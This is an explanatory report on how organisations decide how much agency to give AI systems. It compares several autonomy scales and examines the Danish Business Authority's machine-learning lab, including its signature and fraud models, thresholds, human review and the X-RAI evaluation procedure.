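# How organisations decide how much agency to give an AI system

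## What does an organisation decide when it sets an AI system's level of agency?

An organisation that uses artificial intelligence (AI) has to decide how much of each task the system carries out by itself and how much stays with staff. The agreed balance is the system's level of agency. Public authorities make this decision when they use AI to process company filings or welfare claims, as do private firms when they hand office work to software. Engineers faced a similar decision long before today's AI, and researchers in several fields have proposed scales for describing the balance.

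Anyone who founds a company in Denmark sends a founding document to the Danish Business Authority, which keeps the country's business register. The law requires the document to be signed. *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that the authority built to speed up the signature check. From an image of the document, the model estimates the probability that it has a physical signature, that it has a digital one, and that the signature is missing. The authority could use these three probabilities in very different procedures.

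Suppose the model gives a high probability that the signature is missing. Under what could be called flagging, a case worker (an employee who handles individual cases and knows the rules that apply to them) still opens every document, sees a flag beside this one and may ignore it. Under holding, documents that appear to be signed go straight through, while this one waits until a case worker has looked at it. Under later review, this one also goes through, but it is marked so that a case worker can find it afterwards and correct any problem. Under automatic rejection, the system sends the document back to the founders before anyone at the authority has seen it.

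A case worker told Asatiani and colleagues that developers ask staff whether a marker should stop a case or let it through for someone to review later.

### The basic terms

A model is a program that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a probability. Programmers fit it to training data, a collection of examples with the right answers attached, rather than writing its rules line by line. Here, the training data would be images of founding documents that someone has already sorted into signed and unsigned. The probability that a model attaches to its output is its confidence score, and a threshold is the score at which the organisation treats a case differently. If the threshold for "signed" is 0.95, a document that scores 0.97 passes and one that scores 0.90 goes to a case worker. Raising the threshold to 0.98 sends both to the case worker without any change to the model.

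The agency of an AI system is the share of a task's judgements and actions that the system carries out itself. Autonomy is narrower and concerns how far the system can act without a person's involvement at that moment. Many writers use the two words interchangeably. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, keep them apart with the example of a system whose only tool is a calculator but which runs all day in the background with nobody watching. It has high autonomy and very little agency, since there is so little it can do. A system with many tools that stops to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. (Their definition of agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, is broader than a share of a task, but the contrast holds on either definition.)

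Holter and El-Assady (2024), in *Deconstructing Human-AI Collaboration*, define agency by who controls the process and who is responsible for the decisions. Responsibility is worth keeping separate from the share of the work. With automatic rejection, the software would do the entire signature check, but the authority would still have to answer for every refusal.

An organisation's aim in using an AI system may be automation or augmentation. FAA's *Automation* (2003) defines automation, for designers of US aviation systems, as a device or system independently carrying out a function that a human formerly carried out. Augmentation means using technology to complement and enhance what people can do. The same signature model can serve either purpose.

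### Three scales

The oldest scale still in common use is Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's ten levels of automation, drawn up for remotely operated undersea equipment. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) developed it further in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. At level 7 the computer acts first and then informs the person. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. The 2000 paper added a separate level for each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out.

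The signature check can easily be divided this way. An online portal takes in the document, the model turns the image into probabilities, a person or the system chooses between acceptance and rejection, and the company receives either its business number or a refusal. Taking in and analysing the document are highly automatic in all four arrangements. The arrangements differ only in how the choice is made and what follows from it, so a manager who reports that the check "runs at level 7" has left out the most important detail, which is the function operating at that level. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes human activity as well as replacing some of it. For example, a case worker who sees only doubtful documents has a different job from one who opens every document.

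Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, start from the person. Their Human Agency Scale has five steps, and it runs the other way, so that a higher number means more human involvement:

- H1: the AI system handles the task entirely on its own.
- H2: it needs minimal human input for the best performance.
- H3: human and system form an equal partnership and do better than either alone.
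- H4: the system requires human input to complete the task successfully.
- H5: the system cannot function without continuous human involvement.

They count H1 and H2 as automation and H3 to H5 as augmentation, and they stress that a higher level does not mean a better one. The scale came with a survey covering 844 tasks. In it, 1,500 US workers from 104 occupations rated tasks from their own jobs, and 52 AI specialists rated what current systems could do. H3 was the level workers most often wanted in 45.2% of the occupations.

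The steps describe what a task needs, which can differ from what an organisation's procedure permits. Reading the office manual is not enough to place the signature check at H3, because H3 includes the claim that case worker and model together make fewer mistakes than either does alone, and someone would have to measure that. Specialists do not find the steps easy to apply either. Their agreement on the feasible level was moderate at best, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.511, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is a reason not to rely on a difference of one step.

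Feng and colleagues wrote their scale for AI agents, meaning systems that use a general-purpose language model to plan and to act through software tools. Its five levels are named after the user's role. An operator directs the work and asks the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any time. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. An approver only resolves blockers and signs off on consequential actions that require approval. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

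An example shows that the roles do not depend on the technology. The model, its tools, its computer and the user's request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States stay the same, and only the user's part changes. The operator plans the research and gets suggested search terms along the way, while the observer gets a finished report. On this view, autonomy is a deliberate design decision. A designer can require a strong agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone if the job is simple and well defined.

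Their proposed test for placing an agent on the scale doesn't fit that view well, though. An evaluator first runs the agent with no help, then allows approvals, then consultation, and so on until the agent reaches a set accuracy. The least involvement needed to reach that accuracy determines the agent's level. But a weaker model will usually need more help than a stronger one under the same design, so the test partly measures competence, which they wanted to keep separate from autonomy.

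The signature check is a much simpler affair than an agent's research project, and the placings below are rough.

| Arrangement | Parasuraman and colleagues, for the choice of action | Human Agency Scale | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging: a case worker opens every document | 4 | H4 | Operator |
| Holding: doubtful documents wait for a case worker | 5 for those held, 7 or above for the rest | H2 | Approver |
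| Later review: all go through, some with a marker | 7 | H1 or H2 | Closest to observer |
| Automatic rejection | 8 to 10, depending on whether staff can look the decision up | H1 | Observer |

Later review does not fit the user roles well, because a case worker who reverses a registration after a week has more power than an observer but did not approve the registration beforehand.

The labels can also mislead people who use more than one scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and measures, lists the five user roles alongside an older scale whose role names describe the AI. On the older scale, a "consultant" is a system that takes on a substantive role only when a human invokes it, whereas for Feng and colleagues the consultant is the human and the agent leads. Two departments could therefore agree on "the consultant level" and mean nearly opposite arrangements.

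### What a single number leaves out

A level is useful for setting rules. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts a company's in-house agents by risk, adopts the five user roles and applies stricter governance controls at higher levels. But after choosing a level, an organisation still has to write most of its procedure.

The organisation has to specify which actions the system may take. If the signature system could accept documents on its own but not reject them, its mistakes would put companies with unsigned documents on the register. If it could only reject documents, its mistakes would turn away founders who had done everything right. A scale of autonomy would not distinguish these two versions, because each handles one side of the decision alone.

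The organisation also decides whether to check a decision before or after it takes effect. Checking beforehand delays every company whose registration is held. Checking afterwards delays nobody, but a company may trade for a week on a registration it should not have had. Whether that is tolerable depends on how easily the authority can undo the registration.

The organisation also decides what share of cases a person sees. If 1,000 documents arrive in a month, one threshold might hold back 30 and a stricter one 400. Both count as holding, and both make the case worker an approver on the scale of user roles, but the office with the stricter threshold needs far more staff and gives the model far less of the work.

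The organisation must also decide who can change the arrangement. At the Danish authority, case workers can move the threshold on some models, and they can mute a model, which switches off its output while the work process continues. Another organisation might reserve both powers for its IT department. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, a study of systems that shift functions between people and machines, describes how the authority to make the shift can lie with the human operator, the computer, or both, through suggestions that each side approves.

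One response is to replace the single number with a profile of the system. Holter and El-Assady do this with three groups of properties, which cover agency, interaction and adaptation (how person and system adjust to each other). They began with 17 dimensions from the literature and revised the set through interviews with nine researchers. They concede that each added dimension makes the description more complex as well as more precise. A profile also doesn't allow a policy to set a limit such as "no higher than level 3". For a company-wide ceiling, the single number is probably good enough, but a procedure for one task must specify the actions, the timing, the share and the right to change things.

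### Fixed in advance or settled during the work

An organisation can fix the level at design time, before the first real case arrives. For example, it can rule that no document goes back to its founders until a case worker has looked at it, however busy the office is. It can also let the level change at run time. Research on adaptive automation covers systems in which control passes back and forth as workload, performance or surroundings change. In the signature task, the office might let more documents through unseen when a backlog builds up. That would save time but reduce checking when staff are under the most pressure.

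People also set the level case by case through how they work. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, from April and May 2026, on the Human Agency Scale. In 72% of the conversations the human led and the AI assisted (H4), and 18.2% fell into H1 or H2. The share in H1 or H2 varied by task and reached 58.7% for making presentation slides, but the researchers conclude that the task alone does not determine the level and that users set it by how they prompt and revise. The sample covers consumer chat and excludes Anthropic's agent products, so it may well undercount people who hand over whole jobs. Chat users also have more freedom than case workers, who usually have a procedure to follow.

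Asatiani and colleagues place the Danish decision somewhere between these two. Staff and developers decided the level of agency while building the models, within the limits of what those models could do.

### Formal and effective level

The formal level is the balance written into the procedure, while the effective level is the balance that actually determines outcomes. Under holding, a case worker formally decides every doubtful case. But if the case worker has only a few seconds for each document and confirms each of the model's suggestions, the effective level is close to automatic rejection. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of the approver role. They also point out that an agent that can earn money only after a user's simple approval carries much the same risk as one that needs no approval, although the two sit on different levels of their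 scale.

The formal level of agency can also be higher than the effective one. A procedure may give a model a large part in the work, while case workers who have found its flags useless open every document and judge it afresh. The organisation is then paying for a system that has no effect on the work.

A high rate of agreement between staff and model does not show which situation an office is in, because a careful case worker will also agree with a model that is usually right. It helps if people can check the output easily. One Danish case worker told Asatiani and colleagues that it takes only an instant to see whether the model is right about a signature. Another of the authority's models estimates the probability of fraud by newly registered companies. A case worker who doubts that estimate can't check it by glancing at a document and has much less to go on.

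## How did the Danish Business Authority settle the level for its models?

The Danish Business Authority has about 700 employees and belongs to the Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs. Its register holds roughly 809,000 companies, which file about 292,000 annual statements a year. Companies submit documents through an online portal called Virk, and the authority checks registrations and statements for mistakes and signs of fraud. It also enforces the laws on companies, financial statements and bookkeeping.

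As the number of documents grew, checking them by hand took up a great deal of staff time. In 2016 the authority began to look into machine learning, which fits models to examples, and in 2017 it set up a Machine Learning Lab. It hired its own data scientists instead of relying on consultants because it wanted to control costs and keep the knowledge in the organisation. *Challenges of Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box AI Systems* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2020) reports that the lab's team leader wanted to cut manual work and keep human decisions for "the more creative or advanced tasks". This general preference didn't settle how to divide any particular task between people and software.

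For their 2021 study, Asatiani and colleagues interviewed 14 people in 21 sessions between August 2018 and October 2020, and followed up with some of them to check their interpretations. One researcher, Per Rådberg Nagbøl, spent about every other workday at the authority, first as an outside consultant and then as a doctoral student. His field diary begins in September 2017, when most of the projects were just starting. The team also read project documents, checked the authority's code repository to see which model each project used, and asked the lab's data scientists to confirm the details of every project.

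### From a case worker's problem to a working model

The process below is pieced together from several projects, because the researchers do not follow a single one from beginning to end.

Most projects start when case workers notice a practical problem in their own work and propose it to the lab, which then builds a prototype with them. The data scientists need case workers to tell them what a fraudulent company looks like and which past cases make good examples. The authority had its own experts label a large body of data by hand for two of the models, one that checks signatures and one that looks for fraud among new companies. A data scientist described a collection of about 6,000 labelled documents, some of which the lab used only for testing. The lab also asked specialists whether the test documents were representative of what the authority receives.

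Case workers and data scientists did not always understand each other. One case worker compared a data scientist's explanation to a teacher explaining brain surgery to five-year-olds. A data scientist said the hard part was getting a dialogue going with case workers, who saw the world differently.

Different departments also wanted different things from a model. Daniel (the researchers changed all the names) worked on company registration, and his team wanted a model to point to areas nobody had thought of. Other control departments preferred to describe a case they had already caught and have the model find more exactly like it. Daniel thought such a model would soon be out of date. The authority had once found a lot of fraud among bakeries, but those bakeries had since turned to selling flowers or making computers. The choice affects the level of agency because case workers decide what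 counts as suspicious when a model looks only for known patterns, but give up part of that judgement when it points to unfamiliar areas.

Data scientists and case workers then compare what the candidate models can do with what the problem requires. For the fraud model, the lab compared several types and found that gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees one after another, performed best. It decided against a deep neural network, which would have been too complex to explain to the case workers. The data scientists and case workers also have to agree on what good performance means. Mark, a data scientist, said the lab could concentrate on making its fraud predictions precise or use a different measure that would probably give case workers more companies to look into. The choice depended partly on how much time the case workers had. Mark described this as a choice of metric,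 but it is also a decision about the level because it affects how many companies a person examines.

When no candidate model fits the problem, the lab and the case workers can break the problem up differently or change the case workers' tasks to fit what the model can do. The second option is the clearest way for a model's limits to set its level of agency, but Asatiani and colleagues do not name a project in which this happened.

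When the prototype is ready, it goes to a steering committee with its documentation, which includes a plan for evaluating the model later. The committee decides whether and when the model enters production. By this point the case workers and the lab have presumably worked out most of the division of labour, so the committee would be accepting or refusing an arrangement that other people designed.

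Outside consulting firms then put the model into production and maintain it, as they do with the authority's other software. The case workers remain responsible for whether the output is correct. They evaluate the model and ask for retraining when necessary. In one case they found a model's output useless and muted it, and the lab took the model down for retraining. Asatiani and colleagues describe this as people reducing the system's agency and then renegotiating it.

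### The eight projects

Asatiani and colleagues list eight projects. Two of the models are random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees and, in these projects, use word counts as input. Two use gradient boosting, and two are neural networks, which pass the input through layers of simple calculations.

| Project | Input | Output | Model | User | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
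| Auditor's Statement | Text on asset valuations from auditors' statements | Probability that the valuations break the rules | Random forest | Case workers | Deciding whether there is a violation and what to do about it |
| Bankruptcy | Register data and annual statements | Probability of bankruptcy | Gradient boosting | Consultants outside the authority | Deciding whether and how to help the company |
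| Company Registration | Register data, annual statements and VAT reports | Probability of fraud | Gradient boosting | Case workers | Adjusting the threshold, investigating, and deciding what to do |
| Land and Buildings | Text on accounting policies from auditors' statements | Probability that the company has violated accounting policies | Random forest | The authority's own experts | Deciding whether there is a violation |
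| ID Verification | Photographs of identity documents | Text from the machine-readable part, for comparison with what the user entered | PassportEye, an existing software library | Case workers | Dealing with documents that do not match or that the software cannot read |
| Recommendation | Data on how people use the Virk portal | Suggested content | Undecided at the time of the study | Visitors to the portal | Choosing what to open |
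| Sector Code | Descriptions of activities from annual statements | A probability for each industry code | Neural network | Case workers | Confirming or correcting the code |
| Signature | Image of a founding document | Probabilities of a physical signature, a digital one and none | Neural network | Case workers | Checking doubtful and apparently unsigned documents, and rejecting them |

In the last column, the entries for Signature and Company Registration draw on the two articles, which describe the division of work in some detail. The entries for the other projects are inferred from the kind of output and the people who use it.

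All eight systems do narrow jobs. The authority preferred to put small models into production one at a time, so that a failure would do only local damage. Six of the eight produce probabilities, such as a probability of fraud, and someone still has to choose a threshold and decide what should happen to a company that crosses it. The Bankruptcy model differs from the others because its users belong to Early Warning Europe, a network that advises companies in distress, and the authority does not accept responsibility for what they do with it.

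### The claim about the level of agency

Generalising from this case, Asatiani and colleagues describe AI development as sequences of actions that case workers and AI systems carry out together as "partnered agents". They argue that the desired level of agency is "determined in the course of developing models" and that the "capabilities and constraints" of the available AI solutions govern it. They see the main capability as processing large amounts of information. The main constraint is that people often cannot explain how a complex model works, so staff have to agree on how much explanation a task needs before they can agree on what the model may do.

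They present this as an implication for theory. They did not measure the level of agency in any project or test the claim against a rival explanation.

Several parts of the case do support it. Case workers had a say in what a marker should do, moved thresholds once a model was available, and muted a model that had disappointed them. Each time, they adjusted the balance in response to a particular model. The researchers also report that no interviewee described a purely technical way of limiting a model, and that people with different concerns always negotiated the limits.

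The study does not record, for any project, what division of work the case workers first had in mind and what they ended up with, so it is hard to tell how much the limits of the candidate models changed their plans.

Much of the same evidence would fit a simpler account, in which law and management set an upper limit on agency in advance and the models affect only the details within it. A team leader called Jason said that the authority always keeps a human in the loop because a company can go to court when the authority dissolves it, and the authority must then document why it made the decision. *X-RAI* (Nagbøl and Müller, 2020) describes all the authority's models as "decision-supportive, not decision-making". If this was a standing rule, no fraud model would have gained the power to dissolve companies, however accurate it was. The claim is more convincing for the choices that the rule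 left open, such as which cases to hold back and how many a person sees.

The lab accepted an inscrutable neural network for Signature because a case worker can check the result at a glance, but it wanted a more explainable model for Company Registration because a case worker can't check a fraud result that way. This difference comes from the tasks at least as much as from the models. Perhaps "capabilities and constraints" should include what staff can check, but Asatiani and colleagues apply the phrase only to the AI solutions.

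### Does a case worker check every decision?

Asatiani and colleagues write that a case worker always verifies any decision that a customer-facing model suggests. But a data scientist called Steven told them that when it is harder to determine whether the model is right, "we can push the cases to the case workers", so some cases may not otherwise go to a case worker.

In the more specific companion article, Asatiani and colleagues report that case workers manually check documents that the Signature model classifies as incomplete, and those it classifies with low confidence. Documents classified as signed go to "another internal agent" for further processing. Asatiani and colleagues do not explain whether this agent is a person or a program, or whether anyone checks the signature again.

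These accounts are compatible if "decision" means a decision against somebody. According to the companion article, the Signature application rejects a document only if a human can verify the judgement and take responsibility for the consequences. Jason's court example is also about a decision that harms a company. On this reading, the model never turns a founder away on its own, but a document can pass the signature check without a person looking at the signature. This arrangement is called "holding" in the earlier comparison of four procedures for this task.

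This is probably what happened, although the articles do not settle it. The researchers report that the efficiency gains outweighed the cost of human checking, and it is difficult to see where large gains would come from if staff still opened every document. (A marker could save them some time even then.)

The two readings imply different levels of agency and different risks. If case workers check everything, the model only makes suggestions. If they check only the negative and doubtful results, the model decides by itself whenever it is confident that a document is signed. A case worker would then catch the mistake when the model misses a signature, but possibly nobody would when it detects one that isn't there. The fraud model leaves a similar gap, because case workers can verify every warning and still never look at a fraudulent company that scored below the threshold.

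The authority also had software that refused documents without involving a case worker. Mary, a chief consultant who worked on annual statements, described about 160 rules that the system applies to a company's filing. Some only warn of a possible mistake, and the company can ignore them. Others, which she called full-stop rules, block the filing until the company corrects the error. These seem to be ordinary programmed rules, such as a check that assets and liabilities match, so they do not contradict the statement that no AI model makes final decisions. But the company still gets a refusal that no person has looked at. The authority's promise of a human check evidently depended on the kind of software as well as on its effect on the company.

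### How much weight the study can bear

Nine of the 14 people interviewed worked in the lab. Only four were case workers, two from Early Warning Europe and two from company registration at the authority. Mary was the only interviewee from annual statements, so the study has little evidence from the staff who check those statements. This is a weakness in a study of negotiation, since the people who build a system may well think they have consulted its users more fully than the users do. One case worker confirmed that staff were involved "more or less the whole way", but the evidence would be stronger if a team that had lost an argument with the lab said the same.

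The interviews were meant to find out how an organisation can use inscrutable models safely. The published questions are mostly about whether people can explain a model's output and to whom, and none is about how the authority divided a task between staff and software. The claim about the level of agency was put together afterwards from answers to these other questions.

Neither article gives error rates for the models, the case workers, or the two working together, or figures for how often case workers overruled a model or moved a threshold. So the study can show how people at the authority reached an arrangement, but not whether it was a good one. Asatiani and colleagues say they could not examine long-term effects. Many of the projects were in use when they wrote, but for the rest the division of work was still a plan.

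They chose the authority because it had advanced technical skills and was committed to explainable systems. Those are sensible reasons for a first study, but they make the authority a poor guide to organisations that have neither. Other Danish authorities have settled the matter very differently. Roehl and Crompvoets (2025), in *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy*, studied automated decisions in four areas of Danish administration, none of them at the Danish Business Authority. In three of these areas (illness benefits, agricultural subsidies and property valuation), software makes 70 to 80% of the decisions without any public servant, and staff handle the cases that are complex or lack essential data. In the fourth, helping people return to work after a long illness, public servants handle every case. The comparison is loose, because two of the systems were still being introduced at the time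 of the study and much of the technology used programmed rules rather than trained models. It does show that not all Danish authorities have a person check every adverse decision.

The authority gave the researchers unusually good access, and Nagbøl's diary is a check on what people said in interviews. But the authority also paid for half of his doctoral position. The IT University of Copenhagen records a contribution of DKK 1,288,388 from the authority to the doctoral project, which ran from 2018 to 2022. This doesn't mean the findings are wrong, but a researcher who depends on an organisation for access and money may be slower to notice that its staff are unhappy. In the literature discussed here, nobody without ties to the authority has published a comparable account of the lab.

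### What the authority did next

While the interviews were still going on, Nagbøl and Müller were turning part of this negotiation into a written procedure. Their method, X-RAI, grew out of a pilot project under the Danish government's 2019 strategy for AI. It has four parts:

- Before launch, a questionnaire on the model's impact asks the future owner how staff will use the model, who will be accountable and how much explanation they need. It also covers the consequences of wrong outputs.
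- An evaluation plan, which staff also write before launch, fixes who will evaluate the model, how often and with what data. It asks what counts as failure and when staff should mute the model.
- At each evaluation meeting, a further form records the current threshold, its history and any reason for changing it. The people at the meeting then decide whether to keep the model, retrain it or shut it down.
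- If they choose retraining, the last form asks what went wrong, what new data they have and whether they suspect bias against, for example, a particular industry or gender.

By 2020 all four forms were mandatory for every model the lab developed. Nagbøl and Müller reasonably count this as a success in getting the organisation to adopt the method, but adoption doesn't show that the forms led to better decisions. Staff had also made little use of the forms that apply after launch. They had filled in the one for evaluation meetings five times, for three models, and the one for retraining twice.

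The procedure helps explain the authority's practice. Staff could revisit the level of agency at a scheduled meeting, with a record of earlier changes in front of them. The authority should also have had some of the figures missing from the research, because the case workers who would normally do the task judge the model's classifications at an evaluation, which yields at least a rate of agreement. Nagbøl and Müller left the analysis of this data for future work.

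The same small group wrote most of the later work. *Designing a Risk Assessment Tool for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Nagbøl, Müller and Krancher, 2021) covers procedures for assessing and reducing risks such as opaque or biased decisions. Nagbøl's doctoral thesis, *Theoretical and practical approaches to the responsible management of artificial intelligence* (2022), includes a paper that identifies five challenges in evaluating AI and proposes five design principles to meet them. In 2024 he, Krancher and Müller published *X-RAI*, a 24-page guide for professionals that presents the method as the result of six years of collaboration with the authority.

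*Seks bud fra en forsker*, an IT University of Copenhagen news item about Nagbøl's research, reports that the European Commission considers the authority's practice in ethical data governance related to AI the most advanced in the EU's public sector. The university is the authority's partner in the research, so it is not a neutral source. Good data governance also differs from a good division of work between staff and models.

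By 2025 the emphasis had moved from launching models to keeping them reliable. *The Danish Business Authority's Approach to the Ongoing Evaluation of AI Systems* (Krancher, Nagbøl and Müller, 2025) describes the authority's strategies for dealing with the risk that a system works well at first but becomes less accurate or more biased as the world changes. It also makes four recommendations to other organisations. Such changes mean that a level of agency agreed during development can go out of date even if nobody touches the model. A threshold that sent the right cases to staff in one year may send the wrong ones a few years later, as the example of Daniel's bakeries suggests.

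The authority also worked with other public bodies, technology companies and financial firms on a white paper about AI assistants, led by Netcompany (2024). The paper offers guidance on developing and using these assistants within existing law. The authority's participation does not show that its own case workers use them.

This evidence can't safely be taken to describe how the authority divides work in 2026. According to the IT University of Copenhagen, the follow-up project that lists the 2025 article among its results ran from May 2022 to October 2024, again with money from the authority. The article is therefore better evidence of practice up to October 2024 than after it. Under its procedure, the authority checks at every evaluation whether a model still meets a need or should be shut down, so some of the eight models may no longer exist.

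## In what sense are a case worker and an AI system partners?

Asatiani and colleagues call a case worker and an AI system "partnered agents" and describe people renegotiating a model's agency. It is easy to accept that work on a case passes back and forth between a person and a program, but much less clear whether the program is also a party to the agreement about who does what.

### One fraud check from start to finish

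Suppose someone registers a new company, and the authority's Company Registration model returns a 0.83 probability of fraud. That is above the lab's suggested threshold of 0.80, which case workers are free to change, so the company goes onto a case worker's list. (Both figures are invented.) The case worker investigates, decides whether anything is wrong and chooses what to do about it. The finding may later become a training example, and the next version of the model will then score similar companies a little differently.

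Each step limits the next. A company that scores 0.79 never reaches the list, even if a case worker would have found it suspicious. The case worker's findings also affect the model. If the lab takes its new examples mainly from companies that staff have investigated, the next version will learn little about the kinds of fraud that the current model misses.

Case workers influence the model slowly, because the authority decided against models that keep learning from incoming data. Jason, the team leader, said the lab trains a model to a certain level and accepts that "it will not become smart until we retrain it". So people have to feed what they learn from cases back into the model. Case workers also benefit from this work. William, a case worker in company registration, said that training the model and seeing its output had given him a much better understanding of it.

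### Delegation to and from a system

Baird and Maruping (2021) describe this passing back and forth more generally. Research had mostly treated business software as a passive tool, but they argue that some systems can now take on tasks and hand them over. Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Task delegation from AI to humans*, quote their definition of delegation as "the transfer of rights and responsibilities for task execution and outcomes to another". In the fraud check, the authority transfers the right to read a company's data and to determine which companies reach the list. It also transfers responsibility for producing a usable score, but not liability for a wrong one.

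Svensson and Keller (2024), in *Agentic Relationship Dynamics in Human-AI Collaboration*, set out the framework in more detail. A delegator transfers rights and responsibilities and a proxy accepts them, and either role can fall to a person or a system. Delegation works through three mechanisms:

- Appraisal is one agent's assessment of what the other has and can do, compared with its own abilities. The Danish lab did this when it compared candidate models.
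- Distribution is the handing over itself. It can be a straight transfer or a negotiation, and it can come with rules on how the proxy does the task.
- Coordination is what follows, such as monitoring progress and updating the rules. It costs the delegator time and attention, which is a good description of an evaluation meeting at the authority.

The task also matters, particularly how complex it is and whether people can split it into parts. Outcomes then affect the next appraisal. Case workers who muted a model with useless output were acting on a new appraisal of it.

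The framework fits the authority less well on the question of who delegates. Guggenberger and colleagues, following Baird and Maruping, take the human to be the individual who works with the system rather than its programmer. At the authority, no individual case worker delegates the fraud score to the model. The lab chooses the model and a committee approves it for use, so a case worker who joined last month works with a proxy that others had already appointed.

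Delegation can also run from the system to the person. Guggenberger and colleagues describe Vara's breast-screening software, which processes mammograms automatically when its confidence is high and refers the rest to a radiologist. According to the evaluation they cite, the combination caught a larger share of cancers and cleared a larger share of healthy patients than either the software or a radiologist alone. They also cite experiments by Fügener and colleagues (2022), in which software was better than people at deciding which tasks to hand over, because people misjudged their own abilities.

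It's a stretch to say the software delegates to the radiologist, though, because somebody chose the confidence level that triggers a referral. Describing the same arrangement, a Danish data scientist said that "we", meaning the lab, can push harder cases to the case workers.

Svensson and Keller's own interviews show that delegation can be lopsided even with a chatbot. They spoke to 17 second-year students in Sweden who had used ChatGPT for programming assignments. Rights and responsibilities passed only from student to chatbot, usually by direct transfer. Students sometimes negotiated rules with the chatbot, such as which coding practices to follow, and in a few instances the chatbot asked for clarification. Even this much negotiation is impossible with a fraud model, which can't reply to a proposal. The interviews are thin evidence about offices, because the interviewer had taught part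 of the course and the assignments had little at stake.

### Who develops the procedure and who selects the action

Murray, Rhymer and Sirmon (2021), in *Humans and Technology*, use the term "conjoined agency" for what people and technology do together in an organisation's routines. They distinguish developing the procedure, which they call a protocol, from selecting the action in a particular case. Either people or the technology can do each of these, which gives four forms. The Danish examples in the table are not from their paper.

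| Form | Who develops the procedure | Who selects the action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisting | People | People | A case worker looks a company up in the register |
| Arresting | People | Technology | A full-stop rule blocks a filing until the company corrects it |
| Augmenting | Technology | People | A case worker investigates a company with a high fraud score |
| Automating | Technology | Technology | A document classified as signed goes through without a person checking the signature |

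The Company Registration model is an augmenting technology. Case workers supplied examples of fraud, and the training process produced a pattern nobody had written down, which separates a score of 0.83 from one of 0.20. A case worker then selects the action.

The Signature model can be augmenting or automating, depending on its output, so a single label for the model would hide this difference. When it classifies a signature as missing, it is augmenting, because a case worker looks and decides. When it is confident that a document is signed, it is automating, at least if no one checks the signature afterwards. It is unclear from the published accounts whether anyone does.

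Both placements depend on treating the learned pattern as the procedure. If "procedure" means the office's whole routine, including who receives a warning and what evidence they need before acting on it, then people developed it and the fraud model only assists. The narrower reading is more useful here because it captures what "a human makes the decision" leaves out, which is that a case worker can choose every action and still be working from a list whose logic no person devised.

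Murray and colleagues write that such technologies can "exercise intentionality" over procedures or actions. "Intentionality" is a strong word for a program that combines many small decision trees, and their classification doesn't need it. The pattern only has to come from training, and the software has to apply it without anyone's approval.

### Can both have more to do?

Raisch and Krakowski (2021) reject the common advice that managers should choose augmentation over automation. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) summarises their "automation-augmentation paradox" as AI's ability both to substitute for human action and to complement human judgement. Raisch and Krakowski argue that each use leads to the other. When people work on a task with a system, they produce the examples and understanding the organisation later needs to automate it. When circumstances change, people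 have to step back in. Automating one task also tends to create joint work in the tasks next to it.

The Danish fraud check fits this quite well. The model can score companies automatically because case workers once judged similar companies by hand. When fraudsters move from bakeries to flower shops, the lab needs those case workers to judge companies by hand again.

Giving the system more agency in one task leaves the case worker with less in that task, but the case worker can gain agency in others. Suppose an office can investigate 40 of the 1,000 companies that register in a month. Without a model, case workers choose the 40 themselves. With a model, its scores largely determine the choice, so case workers lose most of that judgement. But they gain the job of setting the threshold and correcting the training examples, and their investigations matter more if more of the 40 turn out to be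 fraudulent.

Asatiani and colleagues write that the AI projects give case workers more opportunities to redesign their own work, and that involving them increases workplace democracy and well-being. The opportunities are real, but the study did not measure well-being. These benefits do not necessarily follow from Raisch and Krakowski's argument either, because a manager can respond to the same model by cutting jobs. Case workers who see only suspicious companies for several years may also forget what an ordinary one looks like, which would make them worse at supplying the examples the model depends on.

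### Is the balance of power more equal than with older software?

Asatiani and colleagues go further and claim that power is more equal between people and AI than between people and many other technologies. They compare AI with enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, the large software packages that organisations use for accounts, purchasing and stock. Their reasons are that the workings of ERP software are known and that its capabilities seem less likely to have unexpected bad consequences.

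Whether a system's workings are known depends on who is asking. The programmers of an ERP system can trace why it rejected an invoice, but the clerk who entered the invoice often can't. The authority also had this problem with imported software. PassportEye, the library that reads identity documents, returned very bad results at first, and the lab found that it was sensitive to the angle of the photograph. Thomas, a data scientist, called this a risk of importing a library instead of writing it yourself. Neural networks are still harder to understand than ordinary programs, because someone with enough time can read an ordinary program's rules, but nobody can read a neural network that way.

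The claim about unexpected consequences is plausible too, since a model fitted to examples can go wrong on inputs that nobody thought to include. But supporting it would require comparing failures in the two kinds of software, which Asatiani and colleagues do not do. Older software also affected people in ways that went beyond its technical faults. *Reopening the Black Box of Technology Artifacts and Human Agency* (Kallinikos, 2002) argued that every technology shapes how people deal with it by defining its subject and organising knowledge about that subject. For example, a clerk whose system offers six categories of expense has to think about expenses in those categories.

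Even if both reasons hold, they don't establish that power is more equal, partly because that claim could mean two opposite things. It could mean that AI has more power over people than an ordinary tool does, which would fit the worry that AI is hard to understand and may cause nasty surprises. Or it could mean that people have more power over AI than over an ERP package, which staff often have to adapt to. The authority's case workers had this second kind of power, since they could move thresholds and mute models.

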